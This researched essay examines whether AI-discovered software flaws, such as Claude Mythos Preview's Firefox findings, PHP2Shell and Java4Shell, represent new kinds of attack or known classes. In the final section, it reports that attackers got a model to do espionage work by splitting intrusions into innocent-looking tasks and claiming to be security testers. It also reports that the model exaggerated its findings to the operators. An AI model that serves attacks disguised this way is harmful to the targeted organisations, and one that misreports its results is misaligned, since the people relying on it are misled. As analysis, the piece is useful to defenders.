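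Only five of the 58 had a publicly available exploit sample, so for most of the others Stone could judge the flaw but not the method of using it. Other exploits may therefore have been as original as FORCEDENTRY without anyone being able to tell. Later discoveries also raised the 2021 total to 69, according to Google's review of 2022, but the novelty count covers only the original 58.

I would still put some weight on the result, because detection bias can't explain why so many old attacks worked, even if it hid some new ones.

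No later review has repeated the exercise in the same form. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. They did not say how many were novel, but they do say that spyware vendors found new techniques for getting past recent protections on phones.

The closest thing to a new class in Charrier and colleagues' review is an Android flaw that attackers could use to escape the Chrome browser's sandbox. They write that this class of flaw and the route to it "may be new publicly", but they had already seen attackers take the same route with older flaws. The Android bug was a memory-safety flaw, so it would not pass the stricter test for a new class.

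For 2026, they expected attackers to broaden their techniques and targets as browsers and phones became harder to exploit, and they warned that stolen source code could help attackers find new flaws. They also expected attackers to use AI to scout targets, find flaws and develop exploits faster, leaving defenders less time to respond.

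## Firefox and Claude Mythos Preview: many flaws, no new kind

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mozilla used an early version to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them in a single release. The flaws that the two organisations have described publicly all belong to known classes.

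### Anthropic's evaluation

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet access and, in a short prompt, essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might be wrong and ran the program to check. It then either reported that it had found nothing or described a flaw, with a demonstration and steps to reproduce it. In almost every case, nobody helped the model after the first prompt.

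The researchers ran many copies of the model at once and gave each a different file so they wouldn't all find the same flaw. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. At the end, another copy checked each report and discarded the trivial ones.

The oldest flaw they describe was 27 years old and in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It combined a missing check with an integer overflow, the same kind of arithmetic error as in FORCEDENTRY, and let an attacker crash machines remotely. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

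A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was more dangerous. Like the flaw EternalBlue exploited, it was a buffer overflow in file-sharing code, and it let anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine running that service. The usual protections against buffer overflows did not apply to that code. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit without human help. FreeBSD is much less common in offices than Windows, so the flaw put fewer machines at risk than the one WannaCry used, but its discovery suggests that tools like EternalBlue are becoming less rare.

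The third old flaw had been in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video library, for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily turn it into a working exploit.

They also reported thousands of other flaws that they believed were of high or critical severity. Human experts checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. At the time, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could give details of only a few.

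Mythos Preview improved most on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the code in web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got partway in another 29 attempts.

The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, not separate flaws, and several attempts could have used the same flaw. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in Firefox 148. The test imitated only the process that handles web pages, without the sandbox around it, so an attacker on a real machine would still have had to escape the sandbox.

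For one browser, which Carlini and colleagues do not name, Mythos Preview chained four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. It also produced nearly a dozen exploit chains for Linux that turned an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. But after several thousand scans, it had not managed to remotely exploit any of the flaws it found in the Linux kernel. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence.

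The individual flaws belong on the lowest rung of the novelty ladder because they are new flaws of known classes. The best exploit chains reach the third rung, as new combinations of known steps. Carlini and colleagues similarly describe the exploitation techniques as well understood, though the flaws and the ways of chaining them were new. They take little comfort from this, because most human attackers also reuse known classes.

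Memory-safety flaws are prominent in these results partly because the researchers concentrated on them. They did so because critical software is often written in languages that allow such flaws, their team knew the subject well, and automatic tools can confirm the flaws. The model also found other familiar kinds of flaw, including logic errors (such as ways to log in without a password) and mistakes in how popular encryption libraries implement their algorithms.

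### What Mozilla found

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* compares two scans of Firefox. Working with Anthropic, Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to find 22 security-sensitive bugs, which it fixed in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview then found the 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

The better model was only part of the reason for the increase. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers had meanwhile built their own system that ran many searches in parallel, removed duplicates and passed the results to the people who fix bugs. They developed it with Opus 4.6, which found many more flaws, and then switched to Mythos Preview. Nobody has published a comparison of the two models on the same code with the same system and budget.

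Fixing the flaws still took an unusual amount of work. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Mozilla drew two separate conclusions about what the model could find:

- It had seen no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find and the model can't.
- It had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

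The first conclusion matters more for the worry about scale. If it is right, an attacker with a similar model could search for every known class of flaw, including those that once took a rare specialist to find. The second is evidence against the worry about new kinds of attack. Neither conclusion follows from the other. A model that found only buffer overflows could fit the second but not the first. A model that found everything humans can find, plus something they can't, would fit the first but not the second.

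The second conclusion is also easy to overstate. Some of the bugs had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years without anyone reporting them, even if an elite researcher could in principle have found them. Once somebody has explained a flaw, it is hard to be sure that nobody would have found it unaided.

Still, the examples support Mozilla. At least five of the 12 sample reports it published describe "use-after-free" bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Another involved a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a counter. Perhaps the most interesting was a design error that let the sandboxed part of the browser send a wallpaper image to the more trusted part for decoding. If the image decoder also had a flaw, an attacker could use it to escape the sandbox. The model had to work out which parts of the browser should trust which, and automated tools struggle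 with that kind of reasoning. But security engineers have long thought about trust between processes.

In recent years, human researchers had found several ways to escape the browser's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, so Mozilla froze those templates in the trusted part of the browser. Mozilla later saw in its logs that the model had tried this route many times without success. When a class of flaw is known, one design change can block even flaws that nobody has found yet. Defenders can't make such a change against a class they don't know about, except by luck, as when KAISER turned out to block Meltdown.

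### Were the 271 flaws all serious?

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Schneier (2026) called the number extraordinary. He agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, as long as they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Several of his readers disputed the headline.

Mozilla listed the 271 flaws under three grouped entries in the Firefox 150 release notes. Those entries covered 316 bugs in total because they also included bugs that Mozilla had found by other methods. One reader objected that the notes credited only three flaws to Claude, and rated only one of them as high severity, but Mozilla says those three flaws came from an earlier batch of reports by Anthropic.

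Another reader objected that most of the 271 bugs were not zero-days. They were zero-days in the broad sense but not in Google's narrower one, because there is no sign that attackers had exploited them. Mozilla rates a bug as critical only if it is already public or attackers are known to be using it, and it rated none of the 271 critical.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. A moderate flaw would require the victim to take unusual and complicated steps, and a low one is little more than a nuisance. So about a third of the flaws were not serious by Mozilla's standards.

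Even a high rating does not mean that anyone has a working exploit. Mozilla usually doesn't build exploits to test its bugs, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more of them. It rates a bug by the symptoms of the crash and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. Nobody knows how many of the 180 were exploitable in practice. (The 181 exploits in Anthropic's test involved older flaws, and the similarity between the two numbers is a coincidence.)

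A single high-severity flaw usually isn't enough to take over Firefox. Several of Mozilla's sample reports describe sandbox escapes, which require the attacker to have already taken over the process that displays the page. Mozilla let the model alter that process's code to make the escapes easier to study.

The sceptical readers were right that "271 zero-days" sounds like 271 ways to take over a computer. But an attacker doesn't need every flaw to be exploitable, only enough of them to form one chain. The 180 high-rated flaws give an attacker many combinations to try, and Mythos Preview had already shown that it could build a complete chain for at least one browser. The worry about scale depends more on how much effort it takes to build a chain than on what share of the flaws would be dangerous alone.

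### Mozilla's case against entirely new forms

Mozilla goes beyond its own results and predicts that future models won't uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability that defy human comprehension. It argues that developers build software like Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether it is correct. The software is complex, but this design limits its complexity. Mozilla concludes that the number of defects is finite and that AI now makes it possible to find them all.

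The prediction is about attacks that are both new and incomprehensible, but an attack can be one without the other. Spectre was new, but people understood it well enough to publish a clear explanation. The worry about new kinds of attack only requires that nobody has thought of an attack before it happens. Human experts might understand it perfectly a week later, but the damage would already be done.

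The modularity argument is reasonable for Firefox's own code. A person can check one module while making assumptions about the rest, and many of the flaws in Mozilla's sample arose where one of those assumptions failed. These flaws were subtle, but engineers could understand them.

It works much less well for what Firefox depends on:

- **Hardware.** Even a perfect review of a browser's code would have missed Spectre, because the problem was in the processor.
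- **Cryptography.** Writing clear, modular code to use an encryption method doesn't make the underlying mathematics any easier to reason about.
- **Links between systems.** Nobody designed the whole internet so that a person could check it. No amount of work on Windows alone would have revealed NotPetya's route through a tax program, and an unknown kind of attack could come the same way.

These are limits on how far Mozilla's argument extends. It would be unfair to treat them as errors, since Mozilla was writing about software like Firefox.

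The claim that defects are finite is relevant to the worry about scale, because it concerns whether defenders could eventually find and fix them all. But it has almost no bearing on novelty, since the finite set of defects in any given version of a program can still include one of an unknown class.

It also holds only while the program stays the same. The mistake behind the FFmpeg flaw dates from 2003 but did no harm until 2010, when developers reorganised the code and turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Mozilla plans to scan changes as its developers make them, which should help, but it will have to keep scanning for as long as Firefox keeps changing.

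Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that if AI does more of the programming, code could become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws could become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. It calls human comprehensibility an essential property to maintain. This is a large concession, because the modularity argument assumes that people can understand the code. If they no longer could, the most likely result would be many more ordinary flaws, but people would also be worse at recognizing something new.

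Some readers had the same concern, including one on the Linux news site LWN who asked whether models would eventually find bugs that no top researcher could, leaving people to trust tools whose findings they did not understand. fraetor (2026) replied in *What about the price?* by pointing to Mozilla's modularity argument. That is a fair answer for the 271 flaws, which Mozilla's engineers understood well enough to fix. It is less convincing for later models and for code that people no longer write.

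### Would reviewers recognise a new class?

Mozilla's search was not well suited to finding or recognising a new class of flaw. Its system relied on test cases that reproduced each problem, and engineers rated many of the bugs using AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid uses of memory. That tool would not have detected Spectre, because Spectre doesn't crash programs. A model that reported a similar flaw might have been unable to demonstrate it, and the system would then have rejected the report as speculation.

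Mozilla also directed each search at a particular file or function. This is a sensible way to find ordinary bugs, but it can miss flaws that aren't in any one file, such as those that depend on the processor or on how two companies' systems interact. Anthropic's setup had both limits, at least for the memory-safety flaws it concentrated on.

However, engineers had to understand each bug to fix it. If one of the 271 had broken an assumption nobody knew about, an ordinary patch probably wouldn't have worked, and one of the more than 100 contributors would probably have noticed. Mozilla's results are therefore good evidence that none of those 271 flaws belonged to a new class, but much weaker evidence that no such flaw exists in Firefox or anything it relies on.

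### Is Firefox running out of flaws?

If AI can find all the defects in Firefox, repeated scans should eventually turn up fewer. More than seven months after Mythos Preview's first results, that has not clearly happened.

Mozilla said in May that Firefox still had hidden bugs to find. By then it had shipped more fixes from the same project in several smaller releases. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counted 167 security patches in Firefox 159, which came out in late October. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* reported that OpenAI's model had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws.

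The fall from 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 to 167 patches in Firefox 159 does not by itself show progress. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), who work on Firefox security, explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox has had a faster release cycle since September, so each release has less time to collect fixes. Mozilla has also stopped grouping the memory-safety bugs it finds itself and now publishes a separate advisory for each. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that counts of published vulnerabilities are not a reliable measure of security on their own.

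The severity of the flaws may be a little more informative. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 as high, 52 as moderate and 7 as low. The share rated high was 65%, compared with 66% of the 271 in April. That share might have fallen by October if the scans had already removed most of the serious flaws. This is only weak evidence that they hadn't, because the two groups came from different mixtures of sources.

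A better test would compare two independent searches of the same version of Firefox. Suppose one search found 200 flaws and another found 100, including 50 that the first had also found. The first search would have caught half of the second's flaws, which suggests that it caught about half of all the flaws and that the total is around 400. The real total would probably be higher, since both searches would tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. OpenAI's figure of 81 can't be used for this comparison because it leaves out flaws that others had already disclosed.

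The evidence so far is consistent with a finite but still large supply of flaws, and also with new code and better models adding to the list of known flaws about as fast as Mozilla can fix them. A reasonable test over the next year is whether scans keep finding serious flaws in code that has not changed since April 2026. If they rarely do, Mozilla's optimism will look justified for Firefox, though many software makers could not assign 100 people to the problem.

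### Google's larger sample

Firefox is one unusually well-defended program. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) looks more broadly at vulnerabilities disclosed or exploited between January 2025 and August 2026, and compares those that AI had probably found with the rest. The risk ratings are Google's own and cover the first eight months of 2026.

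| | Probably found by AI | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Lead to remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk | 4% | 3% |

Google says that AI is changing the types of vulnerabilities that people discover. The change is in the mix of known types, so it doesn't support the worry about new kinds of attack. Remote code execution is a result of an attack, and flaws of many old classes can lead to it. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, reports that AI agents are more likely to find memory corruption and logic errors that older tools miss, and both are known classes.

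The table is also less alarming than the first row suggests, because most of the difference in risk is a shift from low to medium, and the share of high-risk flaws is almost the same. Google thinks the pattern is largely due to researchers' choice of targets, since they tend to point their agents at critical infrastructure and the boundaries between levels of access. An agent working on such code will find more flaws that matter, even if it is no better than a human at judging which ones do.

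The figures have other weaknesses. Mascellino gives the percentages without the number of AI-found flaws behind them, so it is hard to judge how much chance could have affected the result. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, notes that public records undercount AI discoveries. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE) has no standard label for AI discoveries, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without adding an entry. Mozilla's three grouped entries in April also caused undercounting. If people are also more likely to credit AI for an impressive discovery than for a dull one, AI-found flaws will look more dangerous as a group than they are.

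Google's analysis is clearer evidence about scale. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Not all of that growth reflects danger, because about 5,000 of the entries in those eight months mentioned the Linux kernel, where automation inflates the count, and Google saw no zero-day attacks using any of them. But attackers exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in those months, already more than the 127 for all of 2025, though still only about one in 431.

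Google attributes most of the increase to n-days, flaws that are already public and often have a patch. Zero-day exploitation rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, although August alone had 22. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits more quickly. Carlini and colleagues had shown that this was possible. They gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

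In one of Google's cases, an AI agent called Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. The flaw was a command injection, another old class of vulnerability. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. The AI was working for the defenders, but the disclosure put customers who had not installed the patch in more danger. Google treats such cases as an early sign and not yet an established trend.

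Other data suggest that AI-found flaws have not been especially attractive to attackers so far. The Next Web reports that the security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, and that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. That was about the same as VulnCheck's rate for all vulnerabilities. The 1.3% rate is well above Google's overall rate, but VulnCheck recorded 495 exploited vulnerabilities in only half a year, so the two firms are clearly counting different things.

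Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* adds that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reported more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published CVE entries, with one confirmed case of exploitation. The CVE count is a poor measure of the number of fixed flaws, because one of Mozilla's entries covered 154 bugs. The single exploited case is more reassuring, though attackers can't easily exploit flaws that Anthropic and the software makers are still keeping secret.

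Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, compared 186 AI-found vulnerabilities with 1,654 from 2026 that attackers could already use. Memory corruption was six times as common among the AI-found flaws as among the weaponised ones, yet the AI-found memory flaws were moving to exploitation faster. Verma works for a security company and 186 is a small sample, but the result fits with Anthropic's exploit test. Most attackers have had reason to prefer easier methods because memory flaws were hard to exploit, and that reason weakens as models take over the difficult part.

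## PHP2Shell: an old kind of flaw in much of the web

In October 2026, the maintainers of the programming language PHP released an emergency patch for two flaws that let an attacker run their own code on a web server without a password. Researchers called the pair PHP2Shell. Nearly 70% of websites use PHP. Officials from the United States to Japan told companies to patch or consider taking their sites down. The expected wave of break-ins did not happen, though one group of attackers used the flaws to take over 25 machines.

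### From the leak to the patch

The security firm Calif found both flaws with the help of AI. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that an OpenAI model helped find one, while TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) credits models from OpenAI and Google for both. Sabin also says the flaws had existed for decades, which seems a little too long, since the earliest affected version in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) is PHP 5.4.0, released in 2012.

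The plan was to publish the flaws and the patch together. But details leaked on 20 October, and the PHP project rushed out the patch the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Everything Is a Web Application, Including Your Firewall* (2026). Greig (2026) reports in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that Amazon saw attempts from 17 October. If Amazon is right, some attackers knew about the flaws three days before the leak.

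Wikipedia and the message board 4chan took some services offline on 21 October until they could patch. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks and airlines also suspended services. Most of the visible disruption in those first days therefore came from precautions. Some NHS trusts similarly shut down their own systems as a precaution during WannaCry.

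### Memory left in the wrong state

A PHP server runs several worker processes. Each worker takes a request, sets aside memory for it, builds the page, cleans up and moves on to the next. If a request needs more memory than the server allows, PHP abandons it partway through. Both flaws involve what PHP leaves behind when a request fails.

- **Memory that PHP has not filled in yet.** PHP may abandon a request just after reserving some memory and before putting anything sensible in it. The code that clears up then treats whatever happens to be there as valid.
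- **Memory that PHP has already released.** PHP may keep a reference to memory from the abandoned request after giving that memory up. The next request on the same worker follows the reference, although something else may now be stored there.

In both cases, an attacker who can influence what is in that memory may be able to make PHP run their instructions. This happens before the website's own code runs, so writing that code carefully did not protect a site.

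These are memory-safety flaws, and the second is a use-after-free, like several of the Firefox bugs. PHP2Shell is an old kind of attack by the test in the first section, because it would have failed if PHP had always initialized memory before using it and dropped references to memory it had released.

The exploit was much less ordinary than the flaws. Researchers at the security firm Wiz, whom Sabin quotes, said proving the flaws exploitable took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". At most, this makes the exploit a new way of chaining known steps, which is the third rung of the novelty ladder. But its complexity greatly affected who could use it.

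### Attempts, working exploits and mass exploitation

In SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs distinguishes a large number of attempts from an exploit that works on a specific server, and both from mass exploitation that succeeds across many configurations. Much of the confusion in the first week came from treating one of these as evidence of another.

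Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, saw thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. By 26 October, the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Of those addresses, 171 were sending code, not just probing.

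Such counts are weak evidence that any attack succeeded. Many come from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to record attacks. Some honeypots, including OffSeq's, only imitate a vulnerable server, so they can log attempts but no exploit can succeed against them.

Better evidence came from Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, whose honeypots ran a real, unpatched copy of PHP. He recorded 35 cases in which an attacker obtained a shell, which let them run commands on the machine, and could match each shell to the request that opened it. However, he had deliberately made the server easy to exploit by giving it a single worker. His results showed that PHP2Shell could work in a real attack, but a typical website is a harder target.

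The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October. Three days later, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations.

Mass exploitation did not happen in this period. On 26 October Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr gave "a firm 'No'" when asked whether attackers could exploit the flaws reliably and indiscriminately. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported more than 22.6 million exposed and potentially affected instances on 30 October. Attackers had not compromised any site running WordPress, the popular publishing system built on PHP.

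### Two mistakes about the evidence

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on 23 October that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency, but withdrew the report two days later. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Unit 42's explanation that researchers had seen an attack on a vulnerable PHP application and assumed the attacker got in through the PHP2Shell flaws. Sophos, another security company, also retracted a report of successful exploitation.

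This is an easy mistake to make when a flaw is so widespread. In the week after the patch, a large share of web server break-ins would have been on servers running a vulnerable copy of PHP, whatever method the attacker used. To attribute a break-in to PHP2Shell, investigators needed evidence like Karimi's match between request and shell.

The opposite mistake was to assume that no reports meant no victims. An attacker had used PHP2Shell to break into Palo Alto Networks firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October, yet on the afternoon of 26 October SC Media UK could still write that there were no known public reports of successful exploitation.

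### The firewall campaign

Administrators manage many firewalls through a web page, which on these firewalls ran on PHP. Dream, an Israeli security firm, revealed the campaign in *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), which describes files the firm recovered from the attacker. Dream suspects a Chinese group and found signs that the attacker had used AI tools. Palo Alto Networks confirmed on 28 October that attackers were exploiting its products.

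The attacker began with a search engine for internet-connected devices, which listed about 19,000 firewalls with management pages open to the internet. About 5,000 of them revealed their version. The attacker kept the 240 that ran a suitable version and were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan or South Korea. The attacker broke into 24 of these firewalls and one management server, 25 machines in total.

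Even an exploit built for this product succeeded on only about one target in ten. It also didn't give the attacker full control, because the firewall's software restricted what PHP could do. For that, the attacker had to exploit Fragnesia, a Linux flaw that had been public since May. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker only left a hidden page for getting back in later.

The other two appeared to belong to a network affiliated with the US government. The recovered files show that the attacker extracted login details and listed the network's users. Dream believes the attacker probably still has access.

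This was serious espionage, but like FORCEDENTRY, it used a known class of flaw against few targets. The ordinary precaution of keeping management pages off the public internet would also have prevented it, since the attacker found the firewalls by searching for exposed pages. On 19 November The Hacker News still gave the total as 25 systems, and no larger campaign was publicly known.

### What limited the harm

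One obstacle for attackers was the variety of PHP servers. In Luitjes (2026), *I want my Wednesday back*, a freelance developer examines the best public exploit he could find. The exploit needed several requests in a row to reach the same worker, but a busy site spreads its visitors across many workers on several machines. It also had to match the server's exact build of PHP, which outsiders usually can't determine.

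Luitjes estimated that trying the 50 most common builds with 1,000 possible worker counts would take 50,000 attempts, at perhaps 10 seconds each. That is almost six days for one website, even without interference from other visitors. He admits that he doesn't develop exploits and that somebody may find a quicker method, but his estimate helps explain why a flaw could be critical and still not suit mass attacks.

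Memory randomisation made the task harder by placing code and data at addresses an exploit can't predict. Few of the public exploits could get past it on ordinary server processors, and the one confirmed by the security firm VulnCheck worked only against a single build of PHP.

Filtering also helped, since many large sites already block suspicious requests and limit how often one address can send them. Tens of thousands of attempts would stand out, and defenders knew what to block because the easiest ways to trigger the flaws were public from the start.

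Attackers sent millions of requests within about a day of the patch, when many servers can't yet have had it, so those attempts must have failed mainly for technical reasons rather than because of fast patching. Patching mattered more later, when it reduced the number of targets before attackers could improve their exploits. It was also uneven. Justin Timothy of the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach that very large organisations were patching immediately, while small and medium-sized businesses often lacked the budget.

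The same two flaws were far more useful against the firewalls than against more varied machines, which supports the explanation based on variety. Every firewall on a given version runs the same code, so the attacker could study a copy in advance and work out where everything would be in memory. The attacker prepared profiles for nine versions. Memory randomisation was switched on, but the exploit could defeat it by making the firewall leak one address. The comparison isn't perfect, because a spy has more reason to spend effort on a government firewall than on an ordinary website.

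### Stronger exploits and old servers

One could reasonably object that the internet was lucky, because much better exploits existed and their owners kept them private. The security firm Trail of Bits had one that its chief executive, Dan Guido, called "production-grade". According to Calderone, Guido said it worked against standard configurations with memory randomisation, several workers and normal traffic, and gave the attacker full control of the machine. The analyst Sanabria wrote that Calif also appeared to have a working exploit, and that the public ones did not seem to work. A researcher at the startup Tolmo said his team had built an exploit in less than a day.

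This objection seems largely right. If Guido's description is accurate, neither variety nor randomisation was a fundamental barrier. They protected websites from attackers who lacked the skill or time to get around them, and the worry about scale is that AI will make that skill widely available. With Trail of Bits' exploit, a criminal group could have done far more damage in the first week, when patches and filters would have been almost the only protection left.

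It also makes the comparison with 2017 less reassuring. The Shadow Brokers leaked a finished exploit, so the attackers behind WannaCry could reuse the NSA's work. The PHP leak revealed the flaws, but attackers still had to do the hardest part themselves. Even with a finished exploit, WannaCry did not appear until 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and on 5 December the PHP patch was only 45 days old.

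On the other hand, no public evidence shows a better exploit in wide use, even though attackers had strong reasons to build one in those 45 days. Each week of patching also makes such an exploit less valuable. Sanabria cautions, though, that public exploits are a poor guide to the exploits criminals keep private.

Old servers will remain a problem for longer. According to a later summary by OffSeq, millions are still vulnerable. The PHP project unusually released fixes for three versions it no longer supports (7.4, 8.0 and 8.1), but the flaws go back to 5.4. Anyone running a version older than 7.4 has to upgrade or get a fix from another supplier. Sanabria notes that PHP is also in old home routers and storage devices, many of which their owners may never update. He considers these low risk as long as they aren't exposed to untrusted networks.

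More flaws of this sort are likely. In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another PHP flaw that can let attackers run code. If something interrupts PHP while it is overwriting a visitor's saved session, PHP may rebuild program objects from data the attacker controls, which is another long-known class of mistake.

### Java4Shell

The Java flaw from the first section, which researchers call Java4Shell, followed less than a month later. Calif also found and exploited this flaw in about three hours using OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Antipov (2026), in *После PHP2Shell — Java4Shell*, adds that models from OpenAI and Anthropic helped Calif's specialist make up for gaps in technical knowledge.

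*A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that a short string of letters can trigger this memory-safety flaw in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java. Oracle rated its severity 8.1 out of 10, compared with 9.2 for each of the PHP flaws.

The disclosure went more smoothly. Calif told Oracle about the flaw in October, then worked with government agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft helped coordinate fixes. Oracle released its patch on 17 November, and CISA issued a warning the same day.

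No widely reported attack followed in November. This is only weak evidence that the danger has passed, because two weeks is a short time and Java is hard to update everywhere. Most large companies use it, often without a complete list of where it is installed. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* that CISA's notice told organisations to look for copies of Java inside other companies' software as well as their own installations.

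### One component in many products

PHP2Shell was two mistakes in a component that many products share, unlike Mozilla's 271 flaws, which were separate mistakes in one browser. Companies that used the component could be exposed without making a mistake in their own code. Cisco listed conferencing and login products as vulnerable, and Oracle listed an operating system, backup software and several products for telephone networks.

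A flaw in a shared component also takes longer to fix, because each company has to add the patch to its own products. PHP's patch came out on 21 October, but Palo Alto Networks did not expect to have fixes for some firewall versions until 29 or 30 October, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026). Most of the break-ins happened on 23 and 24 October.

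An ordinary flaw can therefore cause a common-mode failure, without any new kind of attack, if enough systems depend on the same component and one exploit works against all of them. Web servers running PHP shared the same flaws but differed enough to thwart the available exploits. The firewalls were much more alike, so one exploit with nine profiles was enough for the whole campaign.

The precautionary shutdowns did not require a working exploit. Banks, airlines and an encyclopaedia suspended services within about a day of each other because they all depended on PHP and could not rule out a successful attack.

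## What attackers have done with AI so far

Attackers have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and with fewer people. In the best-documented case, a state-sponsored group had a model carry out most of an espionage campaign in 2025 using ordinary hacking tools. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Neither case involved a new class of attack, though attackers' AI has since begun to find unpublished flaws.

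### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations. According to the company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

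Human operators chose the targets. Software they had written then split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of the model. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in mainly to decide whether to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. In one sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

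The flaw in that sequence let the attacker make a server send requests that an outsider could not send directly. This class of flaw, called server-side request forgery, is well known. The group also relied on ordinary open-source tools that security testers use, including network scanners and password crackers, and its own software mostly connected these to the model.

The model also made many mistakes, including exaggerating its findings, reporting login details that didn't work, and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check all of its output, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors also make the 80% to 90% figure less impressive, since it measures the share of the work the model did, whether or not that work was useful.

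The most obvious novelty was speed. At its peak, the model made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Thirty targets is not many for a state, but pursuing them in parallel would normally take a sizeable team. The case is weaker evidence about who can now carry out such attacks, because this group was already professional and well funded. The success rate is also hard to judge without knowing how a human team would have done against the same targets.

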